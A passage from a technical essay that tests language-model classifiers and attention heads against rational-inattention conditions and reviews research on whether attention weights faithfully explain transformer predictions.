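The actual total is 3.35 + 28.40 = 31.75, and swapping would give 3.55 + 26.80 = 30.35, so the data pass NIAC. If people had instead been right 71% of the time for 5 points and 67% of the time for 40, they would have earned 30.35, and swapping would have given them 31.75. Their choices would then fail NIAC because they would have used their better information where it was worth less, although each set of guesses would still pass NIAS.

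The experimenter doesn't need to know what information costs. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) give a short derivation. If cⱼ is the cost of the information acquired in problem j, an optimal agent satisfies

G(j, j) − cⱼ ≥ G(j+1, j) − cⱼ₊₁

for every problem in the sequence. Adding up these inequalities puts each cost on both sides once, so the costs cancel and leave NIAC. Caplin and Dean proved the converse, that suitable costs exist whenever NIAC holds.

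### What a pass leaves open

An agent that satisfies both conditions behaves as if it had *some* information cost, though not necessarily Shannon's. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either condition in 81% of participants in their experiment on incentives, but most participants responded less to higher rewards than a Shannon cost predicts.

In the combined data, people responded to higher rewards much less than a Shannon agent would. With two equally likely states and a reward of r for a correct guess, a Shannon agent is right with probability exp(r/λ) / (1 + exp(r/λ)). People were right 67% of the time for 5 points, which implies a λ of about 7.1 points per nat. An agent with that λ would be right 99.7% of the time for 40 points, but people were right only 71% of the time, and only 75% of the time for 95 points. Averaging over people with different values of λ can flatten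 the response, but Dean and Neligh also found the weak response in individuals.

A pass also doesn't show that the agent chose its information. In signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, an agent receives a noisy signal whose quality it can't change, and then takes the best action. Such an agent satisfies both conditions. To rule it out, Dean and Neligh tested Matějka and McKay's prediction that adding a new option can make people choose an existing one more often. They found this effect, which can't occur if an agent has fixed information or follows a random utility model.

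#### Testing for a fixed capacity

Sims's original agent had a fixed capacity instead of a price per nat. Caplin, Martin and colleagues derived the first general test for agents of this type, called no improving switches (NIS). It requires that, for every pair of problems i and j, the agent's actual earnings in j be at least G(i, j). If the agent could have acquired the information from problem i at no extra cost, it should have used that information in problem j whenever doing so would have earned more.

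In the table of earnings, this means each actual figure must be the largest in its column. The ball data fail the condition because 3.35 is less than 3.55. When two states are equally likely and carry the same reward, the condition requires accuracy to be the same whatever the size of that reward.

Caplin, Martin and colleagues rejected NIS in tasks where people judged the colours of balls, counted balls or recognised shapes. They couldn't reject it in a task where people judged angles. Higher rewards barely improved accuracy in that task, and people may have reached the limit of their eyesight. The test covers any fixed set of possible ways to learn, so passing it doesn't show that the limit is on Shannon information in particular.

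They also cite an algorithm trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, which violated NIS but not NIAS or NIAC. This is surprising because a network of fixed size looks like a clear case of fixed capacity. One possible reason is that training doesn't always find the best use of a network's capacity, so a network trained for one set of incentives can end up with information that would have served another set better.

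### Tests on hate-speech classifiers

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, first released in 2024, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) tested an agent built on Meta's LLaMA against Caplin and Dean's conditions. The agent sorted texts into six levels of hate speech, and the data set contained 200 pairs, each giving a text's true level and the agent's label. They concluded that the agent was rationally inattentive and worked out payoffs that would make its labels optimal. Correct labels generally had higher payoffs than wrong ones, and the highest payoff was for recognising the most toxic texts.

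The sample of 200 pairs is small, averaging fewer than six for each of the 36 combinations of level and label. A bigger problem is that Jain and Krishnamurthy didn't fix the payoffs in advance. Their method looks for any payoffs that satisfy the conditions, and these can differ between environments (the settings in which they observe the agent).

With that much freedom, almost any behaviour passes the tests. If all the probabilities are positive, the logarithmic payoffs from the umbrella example make the labels optimal for a Shannon agent in every environment, so NIAS and NIAC both hold. Even a classifier that mislabelled nine texts out of ten would pass, because the payoffs could favour mistakes.

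Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that trivial payoffs can satisfy the conditions, so they look for the payoffs that satisfy them by the widest margin. This excludes constant payoffs, which any behaviour maximises. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) also excludes them in tests on consumers. But the logarithmic payoffs satisfy the conditions by a positive margin, except in special cases such as when the labels are unrelated to the text. The reconstructed payoffs are better read as a summary of how the agent labels texts than as evidence that it economises on information.

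#### A test with known payoffs

*Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory* (Zhao and Abdi, 2026) removed this freedom by giving a correct label a payoff of 1 and a wrong one 0. Zhao and Abdi asked GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini-2.5 and Gemini-2.0 whether online comments were hate speech, using 400 comments, half of them hateful, at 11 levels of distortion. The text was intact at the lowest level, and at the highest every word had scrambled, replaced, missing or extra characters.

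They tested only NIAS. Their inequality holds exactly when a model flags hateful comments at least three times as often as harmless ones. The factor of three comes from allowing for the chance that distortion hides the hateful content. GPT-5.2 passed at every level of distortion, with a ratio that never fell below about 4.8. It flagged 89% of hateful comments and 12% of harmless ones when the text was intact, and 21% and 2% when every word was distorted. The other three models showed no significant violation.

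Many systems that don't choose their information could pass the same test. For example, a filter with a fixed list of slurs would pass if it flagged 60% of hateful comments and 10% of harmless ones.

Zhao and Abdi left out NIAC because only the distortion changed between environments, and their model treats this as a change in the prior, not the rewards. The omission is consistent with the theory, because Caplin and Dean's conditions don't restrict how an agent responds to a new prior. But NIAC is the condition that concerns the choice of information. Without it, the experiment shows that the models make sensible use of what they detect in a text, but not whether they detect less to save on information costs.

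Zhao and Abdi may also have helped the models by batching comments with the same correct label, since a model could use the rest of the batch as a clue to the right answer. They batched the comments this way because they had found that one hateful comment in a batch made a model more likely to flag the others.

### Fitting a cost is not testing for one

Zhao and Abdi also fitted a rational inattention model to the 44 accuracy figures. In their model, distortion hides the hateful content of some comments, and a Shannon agent then classifies what remains. The model has six parameters: a ratio of reward to information cost for each of the four language models, and two for the effect of distortion. With the reward set to 1, the estimated information costs per nat were 0.56 for GPT-3.5, 0.63 for GPT-5.2, 0.68 for Gemini-2.5 and 0.85 for Gemini-2.0.

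Zhao and Abdi report a close fit and interpret a higher information cost as a sign that a model attends less to the text. But the fit assumes that this cost causes the errors. On intact text, the formula only converts a cost into a predicted accuracy. GPT-5.2's cost of 0.63 gives a predicted accuracy of 83%, but its actual accuracy was 88.5%. A model that had seen little online slang in training would get the same high cost as one that understood the slang but saved effort.

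The estimates also depend on the texts. In a second experiment with 1,000 comments and additional data sets, GPT-5.2's cost fell to 0.35 under the same mixture of distortions, and GPT-3.5 went from the lowest cost to the second lowest. Within that experiment, the costs changed little when Zhao and Abdi varied the type of distortion. This stability makes the costs useful for describing how robust a classifier is, but any stable measure of accuracy could do the same.

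Testing the theory would have required changing the reward for a correct answer, using the information cost estimated at one reward to predict accuracy at another, and checking the prediction. It isn't obvious how to do this with a model that answers in one token, because it performs the same computation whatever reward is stated in the prompt. A model that can reason before it answers would be a better subject, since it could reason for longer when the reward is higher.

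### Identical portfolios and irrelevant options

The most detailed study of how language models choose wasn't designed to test rational inattention. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster read the output scores directly for the seven open-weight models and relied mainly on repeated answers for the five proprietary ones.

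The models largely met several standards of rational choice. All 12 preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both, and their preferences rarely formed cycles.

The models did much worse when both letters stood for the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster scored each model from 0 (always the same letter) to 1 (an even split) on 170 such pairs. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average, 0.836, equivalent to a split of about 58 to 42. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, and Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000. Most of the open-weight models favoured the first option.

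Rational inattention allows any split between duplicates such as these, because the choice doesn't affect the payoff. The bias matters more when two portfolios are nearly equal in value, since it could then determine the answer. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented other pairs in both orders and averaged out the effect of position.

Even after such a correction, adding a third, clearly worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two. Gemma 4's average score corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score to a change of about 17%.

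This violates Luce's axiom. A rationally inattentive agent can violate it too, but the simplest versions of the theory don't predict a violation here. An agent that knows in advance that the third portfolio is worse never takes it, so its other choices stay the same. If the three positions look alike in advance, a Shannon agent follows plain softmax, so the odds also stay the same. Beliefs between these extremes could change the odds, so the result doesn't refute the theory. Sensitivity to how the options are presented seems a more likely cause, though. The models with the strongest position bias also tended to show large changes in the odds.

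*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) tested two newer language models on 8,807 different lists of options and found that DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed closer to a random utility model than GPT-6 Luna did. This comparison doesn't favour rational inattention for either language model, because departures from random utility can have different causes. A rationally inattentive agent may depart from it when a new option gives the agent a reason to learn, but a language model may also depart from it by reacting to the order of a list.

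### Outputs and attention heads

Zhao and Abdi identify a transformer's attention mechanism as the part that acquires information, and Jain and Krishnamurthy describe self-attention as a special type of rational inattention. But both experiments record only the final labels, which also depend on feed-forward layers, the output softmax and how the answer is sampled.

Sampling temperature alone can change the estimated cost of information. Suppose a model always gives the correct label an output score 1.6 higher than the wrong one. At a temperature of 1, it answers correctly 83% of the time, and a fitted Shannon model with a reward of 1 gives a cost of 0.63 per nat. If the user raises the temperature to 2, accuracy falls to 69% and the estimated cost doubles to 1.25. The attention weights in every head stay the same, because the temperature affects only how the model draws its answer.

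Networks without attention heads can produce the same kind of result. Zhao and Abdi cite earlier work that interpreted convolutional networks, image classifiers that usually have no attention heads, as rationally inattentive. If a model's outputs did not fit the theory, the cause would be just as hard to trace, since later layers could misuse information that the heads had selected well.

### What a test on one head would need

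The ball experiment suggests a design for testing a single head. The experimenter would need to know the state, set the payoffs, vary the stakes and record the choices.

In a two-token version of single-location regression, the state is the position of the relevant token. The experimenter generates the data, so they know the state and can make both positions equally likely.

An attention head normally returns a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. To match the economic choice problem, the experimenter could instead have the head draw one token at random, using its attention weights as the probabilities, and return only that token's value vector.

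The payoff must be measured without using the attention scores. One option is to replace the head's output with each token's value vector in turn and record the prediction loss. A token's payoff is then how much its vector lowers the loss.

Training could vary the stakes by counting errors more heavily in some texts than in others, for instance four times instead of once, with a marker in each text to indicate its weight. One head would then face two decision problems, and its queries could depend on the marker. Writing "this is important" in a prompt to a trained model would not be enough, because the words don't change what training rewarded. Buchanan and Foster showed that training can set payoffs for a whole model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to show chosen levels of risk aversion.

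Suppose the head draws the relevant token 80% of the time at the lower stakes. The theories make different predictions for the higher stakes:

- With a Shannon cost, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to the stakes. The odds rise from 4 to 4⁴ = 256, and the head draws the relevant token 99.6% of the time.
- With some other information cost, accuracy could rise by less. An increase to 90% would pass NIAC and fail NIS.
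- With a fixed capacity for each text, accuracy stays at 80%.
- With no information cost at all, accuracy also stays the same once training has finished, because multiplying the loss by four doesn't change which weights minimise it.

The last two cases would be hard to tell apart with this experiment alone, but giving the two positions different stakes within the same text would help. A head with a fixed capacity could make fewer mistakes about the more valuable token by making more about the other. But a head without a capacity limit might also favour the more valuable token when its readings are noisy, so the experimenter would have to compare the head's choices with the best possible use of the same readings.

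Several other things could make accuracy rise with the stakes. Texts that count four times as much produce larger gradients, so the head may learn them sooner. The two groups should therefore be compared only after both have stopped improving. Both groups also share matrices, so improving performance on one may worsen it on the other. Many training methods penalise large matrix entries, which discourages sharp attention weights, and higher stakes would partly overcome that penalty. Repeating the experiment without the penalty would show whether it was responsible.

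If accuracy did follow the Shannon prediction, the experimenter could then test whether the penalty on information is √dₖ per nat. Quadrupling dₖ should double the penalty and so halve the rate at which the log odds rise with the stakes. The experimenter would have to hold the lengths of the queries and keys fixed, since training could otherwise cancel the change by rescaling them.

The experimenter should also train heads with sparsemax or sigmoid weights on the same task. If those heads also passed NIAS and NIAC, the softmax head's pass would be no reason to single out softmax as the rationally inattentive form of attention.

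## Do attention weights explain what a model does?

When attention weights are drawn as a heat map over a text, they seem to show which words led to the model's answer. The question of whether they really show this does not depend on the theory of rational inattention. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change the weights and record the effect on the answer.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

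*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A heat map of attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation has to identify what caused the output, so if it gives a word as the reason, removing that word's influence should change the answer or at least make the model less confident. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used.

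Faithfulness comes in degrees, and researchers can't observe it directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring it as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Different weights, same prediction

The best-known debate about attention weights began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mainly studied recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a classifier turned the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

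Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One such measure is the gradient, or how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input. They ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the recurrent networks, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the data set and the class. For simpler networks that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

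Jain and Wallace also reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to the word "waste" and scored the review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

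To see how common this was, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed 0.69 nats. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. The main exception was the notes of patients whom the network had diagnosed with diabetes. A few words in these notes probably revealed the diagnosis, so moving attention off those words changed the output.

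Such different weights can give the same answer when the word vectors they average contain similar evidence. Suppose a recurrent layer has spread a review's negative tone over the whole text, so that three word vectors provide evidence of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a negative verdict. Any set of attention weights then gives an average between 0.9 and 1.1.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layers that compute them and searched for new ones separately for each text. The long film reviews average 179 tokens, so the search could adjust about 179 weights to preserve a single prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be correct without being the only correct one.

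They ran their own tests on recurrent networks, first checking whether the networks needed attention at all by setting all the attention weights equal. On two sets of news texts, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) by less than 0.01. They dropped these data sets, since attention weights can hardly explain predictions that don't depend on them. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

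Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions on every text while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This is harder than adjusting the weights for each text separately, and they concluded that the earlier search had greatly exaggerated how freely the weights can vary. On the long film reviews, however, one adversary still classified as well as the original, with an F1 score of 0.905, even though its weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original's.

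In their last test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
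| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights were useful on all four data sets, while the adversary's were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. So training puts weight on words that are informative about the answer. This doesn't show that the recurrent network relied on those words in a particular text, because the adversary made nearly the same predictions with weights that were useless to the simple network. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the adversaries should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the one faithful interpretation of a prediction.

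### Removing what gets the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to add to 1, and ran the classifier again.

In one set of networks, the final attention layer averaged sentences instead of words. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is weak evidence that the weights reflect importance. But for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the classification.

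Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one after another, in ranked order, until the classification changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which here measures how the decision responds to a change in each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In networks with no mixing, attention weights generally did as well as gradients or better.

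This fits the explanation that mixing is the problem. Once a recurrent layer has spread the evidence over many vectors, no small group of them is essential, and a weight on the vector for "waste" is no longer a weight on the word itself. Jain and Wallace's correlations, which were much higher without recurrence, also support this explanation.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

None of these three papers tested a transformer, which uses attention to mix information between words. The models they tested did this by other means, so a transformer's attention weights probably matter more. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that shuffling a transformer's attention weights substantially lowered its performance in classifying single texts, in a task with pairs of texts and in translation. In translation, performance fell most where the shuffle nearly cut off information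 about the source sentence.

The type of task also matters. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), attention weights in the same experiments agreed with other importance measures and with human judgements when the task involved two texts, but not when it involved one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's method of training adversaries to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the method failed to produce different weights. A likely reason is that a question makes only one part of a passage relevant, whereas the tone of a film review is spread throughout the review.

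So the claim that attention weights barely affect predictions is mostly a finding about recurrent classifiers. If shuffling the attention weights ruins a transformer's answers, that shows only that the weights matter collectively. It doesn't show that the token with the largest weight mattered most, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did.

### What the weights leave out

#### Value vectors

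A head multiplies each token's value vector by the token's attention weight and adds up the results. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, after the head's output matrix has transformed it, instead of looking at the weight alone. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5, the weighted vectors have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more than five times as much.

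Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, an early transformer that predicts hidden words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The tokens that mark the boundary between paragraphs got very large weights but contributed little, as attention sinks do. For these tokens, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so short vectors largely offset the large weights. This explains an earlier finding that changing the weights on these markers had almost no effect on BERT's predictions.

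BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (correlation 0.75), but a word's average attention weight was almost unrelated to how common it was (0.06). Someone who looked only at the weights would miss this. In a German-to-English translation model, matching words between the two languages was also more accurate when based on the lengths of the terms than on the weights.

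The directions of the vectors also matter, not just their lengths. If a head adds two terms of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions, they cancel and the head outputs zero. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compared several measures by removing tokens and checking how well each measure had predicted the effect. Attention weights alone did worst on every task. Multiplying them by the lengths of the value vectors helped, and accounting for direction gave the largest improvement.

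Vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, have a similar problem. *LeGrad* (2025) reports that their "register" tokens, which hold no part of the image, often get large attention weights even though changing those weights barely affects the result.

#### Layers

All of this concerns one head in one layer. Later layers attend to vectors that already mix several words, so a weight on a position isn't a weight on the word there. A popular correction, attention rollout, follows the mixing through the whole network. It takes the table of attention weights A in each layer, averages it with the identity matrix I to represent the part of each vector that the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results:

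rollout = [(A⁽ᴸ⁾ + I)/2] × … × [(A⁽¹⁾ + I)/2]

For example, in a two-layer network reading a two-word text, the second word might give the first a weight of 0.4 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. Rollout assigns the first word 0.05 directly through the second layer, plus 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 that had already reached the second word's vector in the first layer. The total of 0.24 is more than twice the second layer's weight of 0.1.

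*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that rollout treats attention weights as the proportions in which vectors mix, so it too fails to account for value vectors. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward layers (often called MLPs), whose output is not proportional to their input and which can amplify a small contribution or suppress a large one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a more complete method, which starts from the model's output score and distributes it backwards through both attention and feed-forward layers, keeping the total constant at each layer.

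### Switching heads off

Intervening on a head is the most direct way to find out what it does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews such experiments. In early ones, the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. When researchers switched heads off, some that attended strongly to neighbouring words turned out to be among the least important. Heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

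Weights can also look the same when a model's behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. When the model had a strong tendency to use the word, its average attention to it in the prompt was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it didn't. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over many heads, so they could hide differences in a few heads. But a heat map of these averages wouldn't help predict whether the model would use the word.

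### Explaining the scores

Interventions on whole heads show which heads matter, but not why a head attended where it did. Researchers at Anthropic addressed this in 2025. Their earlier method traced how one part of a model influences another while holding the attention weights fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the method showed that the model had attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it hadn't attended to some other word.

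Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap by breaking down the attention scores. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to write each token's vector as a sum of a few features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If the querying token's vector is f₁ + f₂ + … and the attended token's vector is g₁ + g₂ + …, the attention score is

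s = Σₐ Σ_b fₐᵀ M g_b

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, apart from some constant terms and a part of each vector that the autoencoder fails to capture.

For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms came from features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the "Sally" token, but only where a chosen 3% to 10% of the model's heads computed their scores. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

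They suspect they had to change that many heads partly because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough. So in any removal test, if switching off a head changes nothing, the head may have been unimportant, or another part of the model may have compensated for it.

In another of their examples, the model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, heads attend from the colour to "banana", but different groups of heads do so. One group attends when the colour fits the object and adds a signal that the statement is plausible, while the other attends when the colour doesn't fit and adds a signal that something is wrong. A heat map that added up the heads could highlight "banana" in both cases, hiding this difference. When Kamath and colleagues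 replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed from yes to no.

This is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation between weights and answers would be. But it comes from a small number of chosen prompts, and the researchers sometimes couldn't trace the explanation further back because the autoencoder had missed some features. The method also explains scores rather than weights. A token can get a large weight because its own score is high or because the other scores are low, and the researchers still have to look for causes of the low scores by hand.

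### Attribution with energy

*The Thermodynamics of Attention* (May 2026) borrows from the physics behind the free-energy derivations and divides the "energy" used in training attention into heat and work. Heat accounts for the change in entropy as the attention weights become more orderly, and work is the gain in mutual information about the target (the correct answer). The framework also calculates the work for each patch of an image as a measure of the patch's importance.

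On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, this measure outperformed both attention weights and Integrated Gradients in three vision transformers with 22 million to 304 million parameters. Integrated Gradients is a standard method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Outperforming it is more impressive than outperforming attention weights, which the experiments with value vectors show are a weak baseline.

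The result supports the measure but gives little evidence about whether attention obeys anything like thermodynamics, because a formula can be useful for ranking patches without describing a physical process. The paper also derives a lower limit on how much the loss must fall for a given change in entropy, which held in 625 settings with small models and at ten temperatures in a larger one. This supports the mathematics, though a limit can hold in every test because it is too loose to rule much out.

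### Letting values affect the weighting

If attention weights are an incomplete explanation because they ignore the value vectors, one option is to change the attention head. *Free Energy Mixer* (Lu and Yang, 2026) starts from the limitation that an ordinary head applies the same weight to every entry of a token's value vector. For example, if two tokens have value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), a head that gives them weights w and 1 − w can only output (w, 1 − w). It can't take the first entry from one token and the second from the other to get (1, 1).

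Their mechanism keeps the ordinary attention weights w as a starting point and adjusts them separately for each entry j. It chooses new weights q to maximise

Σᵢ qᵢvᵢⱼ − (1/β) D(q‖w)

where vᵢⱼ is entry j of token i's value vector and β sets how far q may move from w. The solution multiplies each attention weight by exp(βvᵢⱼ) and rescales the results to add to 1. The head then outputs the maximum itself,

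(1/β) log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(βvᵢⱼ)

With equal weights and β = 10, the two tokens above give about (0.93, 0.93).

This is the formula from Theorem 1, with the attention weights as default weights and the value entries as payoffs. Since w need not equal the average of q, the formula corresponds to the theory of costly control rather than rational inattention. The designers deliberately included the penalty, so this mechanism does trade payoff against the penalty, but that is not evidence that standard heads do the same.

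Lu and Yang trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Over 16 tests, their version had an average rank of 2.06 among nine designs, compared with 4.56 for a standard transformer. Part of the gain comes from two other features of the full design, a gate and a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. On artificial tasks, a standard transformer averaged 74.7. Letting values affect the weighting raised this to 76.1, learning how strongly they do so raised it to 77.5, and the full design reached 80.2. Lu and Yang didn't have the computing power to test very large models or very long texts.

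The mechanism's adjusted weights are more informative than ordinary attention weights, since each equals the rate at which the output responds to that token's value. But a head has a separate set for each entry of its value vectors, so no single heat map can show them all. For example, with β = 1, three tokens could have attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In an entry where their values are 0, 1 and 3, the adjusted weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, so the token with the smallest attention weight has the largest adjusted weight. In another entry, where the values are 3, 0 and 0, the adjusted weights are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01.

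### What an optimality result could add

A model's answer depends on how it computes the attention scores, how softmax turns them into weights, and what the rest of the network does with the result. The theorem that softmax weights are optimal concerns only the second step.

The theorem doesn't involve value vectors. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the two value vectors changes the lengths of the contributions from 0.09 and 0.5 to 4.5 and 0.01. The scores and weights stay the same, so the weights are still optimal. Nguyen and Zhu's bounded-rationality measure also stays the same, so someone who checks it before relying on a model's response can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

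Optimality doesn't settle the dispute over alternative weights, because the theorem's objective doesn't include the model's prediction. Only one set of weights is optimal for a given set of scores, so the weights that Jain and Wallace substituted were suboptimal, but that isn't enough to dismiss them as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries also compute their weights with softmax, so the original network and its adversary each have the uniquely optimal weights for their own scores. The weights are very different and the predictions are nearly the same, so optimality is no reason to prefer either set as an explanation.

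*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. It cites earlier work on methods that give the same results when a model's parameters are replaced with random numbers, and so explain nothing about the model. Attention weights pass this randomization test because they change with the parameters, but the claim that they are optimal fails it, since that claim also holds for untrained heads.

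The theorem also takes the scores as given, so calling them payoffs doesn't help explain why a token gets a high score. Kamath and colleagues could explain why "Sally" got a high score by identifying and then removing the features responsible.

Attention weights would explain more if experiments showed that training makes each score match the measured benefit of attending to the token. The weights would then indicate which tokens have been useful to a head, and the theory would explain why the head attends to them. But the benefit would be an average over many texts, so it might not explain what the model does in one of them. If a head attends to the wrong name in a story and the model gives a wrong answer, the theory might explain why attending in that way works well in most stories. To learn whether the name caused this mistake, someone would still have to remove its contribution and see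 whether the answer changed.
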